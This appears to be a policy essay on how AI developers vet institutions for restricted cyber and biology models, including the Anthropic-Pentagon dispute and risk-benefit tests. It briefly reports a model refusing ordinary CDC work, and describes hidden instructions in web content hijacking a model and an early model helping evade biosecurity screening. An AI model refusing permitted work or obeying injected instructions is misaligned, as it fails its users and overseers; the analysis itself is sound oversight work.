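| Accidental exposure | Low | Higher: the firm's files contain exploits and its clients' unfixed flaws |
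| Stolen credentials | Medium | Higher: the login comes with weaker safeguards |
| Access left open | Medium | Higher if testers leave often |

The Ohio firm's reviewer should worry more about logins, departing staff and stored files than about jailbreaks, even though RUSI gives jailbreaks its highest rating for an evaluator. The reviewer might ask when the last tester left, how soon the firm closed that person's accounts, and where it keeps finished exploits.

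The firm would probably also connect Claude to its scanning tools, a risk covered in another row of the matrix. Hurel and colleagues give a medium rating to the danger that hidden instructions in outside content could hijack the model, and a high rating to the danger that a tampered tool would let an attacker keep coming back. A hostile web page could hijack the model this way during a test. Outbound network limits would reduce both risks, so the reviewer should ask to see the outbound rules the firm used in a recent test.

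The ratings come from research, reported incidents and expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are still hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. The matrix is therefore more useful for choosing questions than for calculating how likely a firm is to lose control of its access.

### Attested, checked or enforced

The weak point in all these arrangements is that the developer mostly takes the institution's word for its security. Anthropic uses a company called Persona to check the applicant's identity, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI checks a government ID and basic business information for GPT-Rosalind. Neither check covers security practices, such as whether staff use company laptops.

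Anthropic asks some Red Team applicants for outside evidence of security, but perhaps not the ones who most need to provide it. A large company's in-house team may submit a security certificate or an audit report. A testing firm can instead qualify with a recent CVE credit, which isn't evidence that it protects its own systems well.

Anthropic enforces some controls in software, so they don't depend on anyone's word. The Console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, including the rule on API keys. It also counts users at the two higher tiers, and if a customer exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number is back within the limit. Anthropic doesn't describe the same check on API key settings for customers who get access through a cloud company.

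OpenAI gives administrators similar tools but leaves more of the work to them. It tells eligible customers to keep GPT-Rosalind off by default and turn it on for a role that only approved users hold. If someone else is given that role by mistake, they can get access to the model too.

The provider mostly relies on the institution's attestation for background checks, control of devices, outbound network limits, misconduct channels and insider-risk controls. Attestation still has some value. OpenAI treats false information in its biology form as a material breach of contract and can demand more documents at any time. A manager who has to sign may also notice that a control is missing and fix it. But honest mistakes easily go unnoticed. The owner of the Ohio firm might attest that everyone uses company devices without knowing that two testers work on their own laptops when they travel.

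Developers could turn more of these promises into technical limits, though software can't confirm that a background check was done well. In Claude for Government, Anthropic already runs the model's commands inside a separate virtual machine and applies a list of permitted network addresses when the model uses tools. A similar product for Red Team users would enforce part of the outbound rule. Developers could also require a digital certificate on every approved laptop, so that personal laptops couldn't connect.

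An independent audit would check much of what software can't. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor might pick several people who left during the year and compare their last day with the date the company closed their accounts. The reviewer must still check what the audit covered, because a report on a company's billing software doesn't cover its testers' laptops. Audits are also expensive for a firm of eight people.

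Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before access begins. A developer could do a small version for customers by video call, with the firm's owner sharing a screen to show the login settings, the list of company devices and a dated receipt for one background check. That might take half an hour. If 30 randomly chosen approved firms all passed, the developer could be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten of all its approved firms would fail.

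## Judging government, military and police bodies as partners

A reviewer can usually confirm a government applicant's identity with one call to a published number. It is harder to determine what the agency may lawfully do with the model, who would notice if it exceeded that authority, and whether the developer could do anything about it.

The law allows a government body to do much more than a company. A tester at the eight-person firm in Ohio commits a crime by breaking into a network without the owner's permission, but a police force with a warrant, or an intelligence service working abroad, may be allowed to do the same thing. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore rules out most of what a developer fears from the firm, but much less of what it might fear from an intelligence service.

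Agencies in a democracy answer to courts, legislators and internal inspectors, who have powers that no AI company has. But much military and intelligence work is secret, so the developer may never learn what those overseers found. A contract is also hard to enforce against a customer that can run the model on a classified network and cancel the developer's other government business.

### Exceptions and separate application routes

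Agencies sometimes need weaker safeguards for ordinary public work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government and its commercial partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

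Anthropic began making formal exceptions in June 2024, when it announced that contracts with selected government agencies could relax parts of its usage policy, the rules every customer accepts. An agency might use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for example, if the law allowed it. The bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

Anthropic said it would consider whether its models suited the task, what legal authority the agency had, and how the agency would prevent misuse. It would also consider how willing the agency was to keep talking to Anthropic and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency was under. These are sensible criteria, but how well an agency meets them can change after the contract starts. For example, a new government can dismiss an inspector or reinterpret a surveillance law.

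Governments have their own application form for Daybreak, but OpenAI's public guidance lists no separate criteria for them. Daybreak is limited to authorised defensive work, which fits an agency protecting its own networks. It is less clear whether a warrant to search a suspect's computer counts as authorisation, and the search would be hard to call defensive.

For biology, OpenAI approves government bodies by purpose. By early June 2026 it had opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners. According to OpenAI, the approved uses are biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefence. It gives these examples of the work it wants to help with:

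- improving readiness for outbreaks
- strengthening biosafety and biosecurity
- assessing biological threats
- speeding up research on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names some of the partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government lab, designs and evaluates medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model to help screen altered enzymes, partly for treatments and partly to characterise new biological threats. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines. A sister programme, Rosalind Biodefense, sponsors access for outside developers, including a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

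Threat assessment needs the closest scrutiny, because finding out how dangerous a pathogen could become may involve planning or making a more dangerous one. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian agency. Allied status, like a treaty signature, is a weak safeguard, because it reflects a country's foreign policy and doesn't show whether its courts are strong.

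A list of purposes gives OpenAI something to check later use against. The company says it looks for use that is materially inconsistent with the approved purpose, and for changes in who is using the model. It can then ask questions, narrow access or end it. How much it can see depends on how the customer runs the model, and a developer may see nothing on a military network.

### What Anthropic refused and what the Pentagon demanded

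US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, began using special models called Claude Gov in March 2025. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed far more than the 2024 example of intelligence analysis, including offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that attack people without a human decision. Both bans were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

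In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated.

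On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The government went well beyond ending a contract. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

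The Pentagon had some reason to worry about a supplier's role in operations. Emil Michael, its negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department phone them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the operation to the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

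### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement provision from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good motives |
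| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | A clean break was acceptable |
| Result | Designation set aside, wider bans blocked | Designation upheld |

The judges disagreed about the danger as well as the law. In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. By then the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

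Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon can't use the same version of a model forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. He raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

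The fear of a remote shutdown looks weak on this evidence. The concern about new versions is more serious, because no test can cover every order a soldier might give. But it applies to any company that trains models for the military. The government also conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models, so the remaining question was whether the Pentagon trusted this supplier.

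Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but other agencies can still use it.

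In April, while the dispute was in court, Anthropic gave government partners access to its restricted Mythos model. NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

### How OpenAI's agreement differed

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By its published account, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes," with limits tied to existing law and department policy. The models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where either required human control, and existing surveillance law would govern their use on private information. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

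OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said the models would run only in the cloud, behind safety software it managed, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Amodei dismissed this safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press.

The two companies named similar dangers but protected against them differently. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold even where the law allowed the use, but had no way to check compliance. OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to existing law and policy, but kept more ability to see and block requests. If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted more technical control from OpenAI than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. The published terms don't show who would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful.

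### Who should decide

Supporters of the Pentagon's position point out that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In April, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had written that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". A company could also set bad rules, such as forbidding the use of its model to defend a particular ally. A commander with twenty suppliers might have to remember twenty sets of rules in a crisis.

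The Pentagon also denied wanting the disputed uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, Anthropic was demanding a say over decisions that the law had already settled. But the denial also weakens the Pentagon's objection to a ban, because a ban on things it doesn't plan to do should barely restrict it.

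The case for the supplier rests partly on expertise. A manufacturer knows how its product fails, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a job where failure kills people. The case also rests partly on conscience. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of several medicines to keep them out of executions, although executions were lawful and elected state governments carried them out. Few people would say that Pfizer took over the states' authority over criminal justice by doing this.

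Laws also lag behind technology. US agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. When people had to read the records, an agency could follow only a few individuals closely. A model could combine millions of records into profiles of everyone in a city, and permission for "all lawful uses" might well cover that until Congress or a court stepped in.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor. They disagree over whether a company may sell with conditions attached, and what the government may do to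 a company that insists on them.

A supplier's right to refuse is easiest to defend when the customer has alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so its refusal did not stop the military from using AI. The right is harder to defend when only one company has the capability. While Anthropic was ahead of its competitors with the first Mythos model, its choice of government partners came close to making national policy. But misuse of such a rare capability could also do unusual harm, so the developer has more reason to be careful about whom it supplies.

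Refusing Pentagon demands can be very expensive. Anthropic submitted evidence in California that the government's measures, if restored, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic could survive that, but a smaller developer might sign whatever the Pentagon sent. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing such demands. If that is right, a government customer's acceptance of a developer's terms will be weaker evidence that the developer was free to set them.

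Even an unenforceable ban has some value, because it gives a military lawyer a reason to object and a whistleblower a rule to cite. But a developer should not treat such a ban as equal to a safeguard it can observe. The developer should also settle the limits before the customer depends on the model, because changing them during a military operation would be dangerous for everyone.

### Caution over military and police customers

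Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is more cautious than its Pentagon contract was. In the October version of the program's rules, Anthropic wrote that it was more careful with organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because there was a higher risk that someone would pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

Government, military and police customers pose a risk because they may want to exploit software flaws rather than have them fixed. A firm that finds a flaw for a hospital reports it so the software's maker can fix it, but a firm that sells to an intelligence agency may earn more by keeping the flaw secret, since an exploit loses most of its value once the fix is out. Secret exploits can also leak. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the National Security Agency, and criminals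 and spies got hold of it. Weeks later, the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted hospitals across England.

The October wording called for caution rather than a ban, and it fits contractors better than the agencies themselves. A government red team that tests its own department's systems can still apply for Red Team Access, the programme's middle tier. Anthropic has since dropped this wording, so a company that sells mainly to police forces can't tell whether it still faces a stricter review.

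Suppose a state police force applies for Defense Access, the lowest tier. Its cybercrime unit wants to analyse malicious software that criminals left on a school's computers. The school asked for help, the work is protective, and the unit doesn't need the ability to write exploits. A reviewer could fairly easily approve access for that unit alone.

A year later the detectives want Red Team Access to break into suspects' phones. A judge would approve each search, which is better oversight than most private testers have. But the same exploit would work on millions of other people's phones, and the police would have a reason not to tell the manufacturer about the flaw. The reviewer should treat this as a new application and ask which law permits the searches, who checks them afterwards, whether the force shares its tools with other forces or contractors, and when it reports flaws. Good answers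 might justify a separate contract with its own limits, but the work would still not be defensive, so the force should not get access through a programme built for defenders.

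## Weighing the risk against the benefit

A reviewer may still have good reason to refuse a genuine, skilled applicant with good security, because the access might do more harm than good. Most applications could also be met with several kinds of access, so the reviewer has to compare these with each other as well as with a refusal.

### Three tests from law

Proportionality comes from law. When a government restricts somebody's rights, judges in Germany, Canada and many other countries ask whether the restriction serves its purpose, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Lawyers call these tests suitability, necessity and balance. A reviewer can apply them to a permission too, since giving someone a dangerous capability puts other people at risk.

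The eight-person testing firm in Ohio wants Claude to write exploits so that a hospital's managers can see how serious a flaw is. The request passes the suitability test if the managers would ignore a written warning but act on a demonstration, unless the hospital has nobody to fix the flaw.

To judge whether the access is necessary, the reviewer looks for a less risky way to do the same job. Defense Access already lets the testers confirm that a flaw is real, which may be enough for most clients. If only two clients a year need to see a working exploit, a tester could write those exploits by hand.

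Applied strictly, the necessity test doesn't rule out much. A more powerful tool nearly always does the job slightly better, so an applicant can nearly always claim to need it. The balance test addresses this by requiring that the slight improvement be worth the added risk.

Research ethics has a similar rule. In the United States, a review board may approve a federally funded study on people only if the risks to them are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, including the knowledge the study may produce. Researchers must also keep the risks as low as a sound study allows, which is close to the necessity test.

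But the same regulations tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying what a study finds. A board could therefore properly approve a virology study without considering whether the results would help someone make a weapon. If a laboratory sends an ethics approval with its application, the reviewer should not assume that anyone has weighed the risk of misuse.

### A ceiling or a balance

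Unlike all of these, OpenAI's published rules for releasing a model set a ceiling on risk. Under the 2026 governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that bring the risk down. The 2025 framework lists what OpenAI's safety panel considers when it judges the safeguards: the model's capability, the harms it could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose, but not the benefit of the release.

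Suppose a cancer institute could save thousands of lives with a model whose residual risk is just above the ceiling. Someone weighing the risk against the benefit might approve access. Under a ceiling, the institute has to wait until the developer finds better safeguards.

A ceiling on acceptable risk is useful because benefits are easy to exaggerate. The applicant wants the model, the developer wants the sale, and both can sincerely expect a cure that the research never produces. If a large enough benefit could justify any risk, applicants who overestimated the benefits of their work could get access to the most dangerous tools.

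The word "acceptable" is the weak point, because OpenAI doesn't attach a number to it and what people accept usually depends on what they get in return. Most people would accept a risk from heart surgery that they wouldn't accept from a haircut. The people who set the ceiling may therefore be weighing risk against benefit without saying so.

A developer also can't tell from a ceiling alone whether a permission is worth giving. A company that wants a restricted biology model out of curiosity might pose very little risk but have no good reason to have the model. OpenAI deals with this by requiring applicants for GPT-Rosalind to show that their research has a public benefit. A developer needs to check both the ceiling and the benefit, and should check the ceiling first so that nobody can use a large estimate of the benefit to justify exceeding the ceiling.

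OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could make that reasoning fail. Reviewers could do the same for each institution in two or three sentences. If they noted that the Ohio firm has eight staff and tests only office networks, they would know to revisit its approval if either fact changed.

### A formula with invented figures

A reviewer who wants to compare two kinds of access can start with a simple formula:

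Expected harm = chance that access reaches a hostile user × chance of harmful use × share of the harm due to uplift × size of the loss

The hostile user could be a thief, a disloyal employee or an impostor who got through the checks. The uplift share leaves out damage the attacker could have done with other tools.

All the figures below are invented. They describe one institution over one year.

| | Lower tier | Higher tier |
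|---|---|---|
| Chance that access reaches a hostile user | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of harmful use | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the harm due to uplift | 30% | 60% |
| Size of the loss | $500 million | $500 million |
| **Expected harm** | **$150,000** | **$300,000** |
| Benefit | $2.0 million | $2.1 million |
| Benefit minus expected harm | $1.85 million | $1.8 million |

The lower tier is the better choice, even though the higher tier's benefit is seven times its expected harm. Moving up from the lower tier adds $150,000 of expected harm and only $100,000 of benefit. A reviewer who asked only whether the higher tier does more good than harm would approve it, even though its net benefit is $50,000 lower.

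The formula also helps show how much checking is worthwhile. If better login security halved the chance that access reached a hostile user, it would reduce expected harm at the lower tier by $75,000 a year. That clearly justifies a half-hour video call to check the firm's settings, and it might justify a full audit.

The size of the loss matters most. If a hostile user could cause $10 billion of damage, the expected harm at the lower tier would rise to $3 million, and the reviewer should refuse even that tier. The decision changes from approval to refusal at about $6.7 billion of damage. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused losses on that scale, about $10 billion by the US government's estimate. The reviewer therefore has to estimate the worst realistic loss from the applicant's kind of access, which could differ greatly between a tool that tests hospital websites and one that attacks power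 grids.

### A proposal for proportionate tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a general scheme with three tiers, in which access narrows as systems become more dangerous. Anyone could use and download systems for learning, even anonymously. Systems for exploration would be open to researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that get stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, all use would be recorded, and the weights would not be public.

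A regulator would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, how independently it can act, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. Nobody should build or run a system above a certain level of capability.

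Toh and Jain also state the rule mathematically. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. Let R be the expected risk, which rises as access gets broader because the developer loses control. The most access a system may have is B = max{X : R ≤ R_max}, where R_max is the most risk the regulator will tolerate.

Toh and Jain call this proportionate, but the formula does not include benefit. They allow the broadest access that keeps risk within the limit, whereas a judge applying the necessity test would look for the narrowest access that achieves the purpose. In the invented example, a limit of $500,000 a year would allow the higher tier even though its extra harm exceeds its extra benefit. Toh and Jain say that access to frontier systems should depend on legitimate need, but they don't explain how to weigh one need against another.

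Toh and Jain's best idea is probably to have a regulator set the limit, since a developer profits from a generous one. The scheme has no worked figures yet. They acknowledge that it depends on testing methods that are still immature, that it would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish their models anyway.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI's life-science model from June 2026 is a good real example because the company published tests of both its usefulness and its dangers. Vetting was the main safeguard, and there was no real-time blocking. The table compares OpenAI's scores for the model with its scores for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

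| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful work** | | | |
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | +2.4 |
| Genomics | 21.6% | 20.4% | +1.2 |
| Applied life-science research | 63.4% | 58.8% | +4.6 |
| Help with real laboratory work | 63.2% | 55.8% | +7.4 |
| **Risk-related ability** | | | |
| Fixing errors in published procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | −0.9 |
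| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% | +9.2 |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | +2.8 |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | −2.5 |
| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | 3.1% | 0.4% | +2.7 |
| Designing DNA that binds certain proteins | 13.6% | 13.8% | −0.2 |

The largest gain is on a risk test, and the next largest is on a test of useful work. Both tests measure much the same skill, working out why an experiment went wrong. A scientist developing a vaccine needs help with this, and so would someone trying to grow a pathogen. OpenAI therefore could not have given its customers much of the benefit without the risk.

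In OpenAI's results, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on three of the six risk tests, though two of the differences are tiny. OpenAI, however, wrote that the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer, beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four of the six. The new model therefore added fairly little raw ability to what OpenAI already had.

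GPT-Rosalind answers many of the biology requests that the ordinary GPT-5.5 would refuse. This is probably the most important difference between the two models, but the published scores don't capture it because OpenAI tests dangerous abilities on versions of a model that hardly ever refuse. The drop in refusals could account for most of the benefit to an honest laboratory and most of the uplift to a hostile user.

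OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's refusals for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and honest biologists don't need help with either. It is less clear that their work required OpenAI to remove all real-time blocking.

OpenAI could have made a narrower exception by keeping real-time blocking for the most dangerous topics and removing it for the rest. The biosecurity group SecureBio sorts a set of 542 test questions by who should get an answer. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a small group of topics that developers should restrict, riskier research that should be available to verified scientists, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone.

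A second layer of protection matters because refusals can fail without anyone noticing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's newest general model, tested with its classifiers off, rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The finding concerns a different model, but when classifiers are turned off for a vetted customer, protection likewise depends on the model's own refusals.

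The published evidence can't show whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 passes the balance test, because a gain of nine points on a laboratory test can't be converted into a number of drugs or attacks. If a pandemic cost $1 trillion, access for a laboratory that gains $2 million a year from the model would be justified only if the chance of that access enabling such a pandemic were below two in a million per year. The chance may well be that low, since making a weapon takes much more than good advice. But no developer could show this from a record of past customers, which is a good reason to rely on a ceiling here.

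The balance also changes over time. In early November, SecureBio saw one Anthropic model go from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to about 57%. Special access becomes less valuable as public models answer more questions, and the risk can rise as the restricted model improves. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from 30 October, covers a successor model and includes a new test on how coronaviruses enter cells. In September OpenAI had promised eligible organisations each new Rosalind model as it came out. It later required a second review for the Research tier, which is a better rule because a judgement about June's model is weak evidence about October's.

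### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Glasswing has produced the most evidence of benefit. Anthropic reported on 22 May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, mostly within a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

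Mozilla's result is more informative because it includes a comparison and is a count of repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model might not explain the whole increase.

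In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was much more critical. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 findings and marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

The 217 fixes should not be compared with the partners' 10,000 flaws. The ledger covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, and *Glasswing* (2026), by the German trade site KIberblick, pointed out that it leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products. KIberblick also noted that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its article with an advertisement for its own products. That is a reason to check VulnCheck's figures, but they match Anthropic's.

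The ledger's count is also lower than Anthropic's other count of repairs. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had told them about. This figure includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) put the May figures at 97 out of 1,596. The share fixed doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unfixed tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

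Some of those reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. VulnCheck counted 34 that had been assessed or were under assessment by early November. Of these, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were undecided. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Even honest use of a powerful model can therefore burden other people, in this case by taking up volunteers' time. The formula above leaves out these burdens, so a reviewer should subtract them from the benefit.

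VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, although patches take time. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand. When there are too few people to review and fix flaws, a stronger model may add very little. A reviewer could ask an applicant how many serious flaws it fixed last quarter and how long the repairs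 took.

Glasswing probably passes the suitability test easily, at least for partners that can repair their own code. Necessity is harder to judge. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security product, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Many institutions could do a lot with a tool like that before they needed a restricted model. It would help most to know how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed, and how many of those a public model would have missed.

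### Marginal risk and rival models

Part of the case for any release is that somebody else will soon offer the same thing. In June, Anthropic forecast that competitors would match Mythos within six to twelve months and warned that they might release their models without safeguards. That period began on 2 December 2026 and runs until June 2027. OpenAI reached that level early with Astra, but it also restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities. A hostile user gains much less from a competitor's model if the competitor also vets its customers.

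If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

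These conditions make it harder for companies to push each other into weakening safeguards, but they don't prevent it. If the least careful developer loosens its safeguards every few months, OpenAI could follow a step behind each time and still be the more protective of the two. OpenAI also judges for itself whether each step adds much risk.

In the invented example, suppose a freely available rival model cut the uplift share at the lower tier from 30% to 5%. Expected harm would fall from $150,000 to $25,000. Even if the possible loss were $10 billion, expected harm would be only $500,000, and the $2 million benefit would again seem to justify access.

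But the institution could use the rival model too. If that reduced its benefit by the same proportion, the restricted model would be worth only about $333,000 a year to it, less than the expected harm. An applicant can't fairly argue that attackers have plenty of alternatives while claiming that it has none. Sometimes its situation really is different, for example when a hospital's rules forbid it to send patient data to the rival, and the applicant should then explain the difference.

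### Objections to the calculation

The probabilities are guesses, and a developer can't easily replace them with evidence. The invented figures for the lower tier imply that one institution in a thousand misuses its access each year. If 200 institutions go a year without misuse, as in the earlier example, the true rate could still be 1.5%, and expected harm would then be $2.25 million, more than the benefit. Showing with reasonable confidence that the benefit is larger would take about 225 years of use without misuse, added up across institutions, or about 4,500 if the possible loss were $10 billion.

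Guesses can still be useful if the reviewer tests how far each one could be wrong before the decision changes. The exact numbers don't matter if the decision is the same for every plausible figure. But if it depends on whether a probability is 0.1% or 1%, the case is uncertain, and the reviewer could offer the lower tier or a three-month trial instead.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem because they can dominate the total. Suppose 99 out of 100 attacks would cost $500 million each and the other would cost $100 billion. That one attack would account for about two-thirds of the expected harm. If it cost $1 trillion instead, the expected harm at the lower tier would be about $3.1 million and the reviewer should refuse. Nobody has good evidence on which figure is right, so the decision would depend almost entirely on a guess about something that has never happened. For these disasters,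 setting a limit works better than adding up expected harm. The developer decides which outcomes it must prevent, keeps the safeguards that prevent them for every customer, and weighs only the remaining risks against the benefit.

Adding up harms and benefits also hides who receives each. A drug company may benefit while people on another continent bear the risk of an outbreak. Unlike volunteers in a medical study, those people never agreed to the risk. Cybersecurity is often fairer in this respect, because when Apple finds and fixes a flaw, the people it protects are largely the ones an attack would have hurt.

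A reviewer can partly account for this by counting only benefits to the public. The reviewer should exclude the applicant's profits and the developer's fees, or the developer will be weighing its own income against other people's safety. OpenAI publicly made this kind of argument in May for giving GPT-Rosalind to biodefence organisations, saying that AI should give an advantage to those who prevent and respond to biological threats. In that case, the public would bear the risk but would also benefit most.

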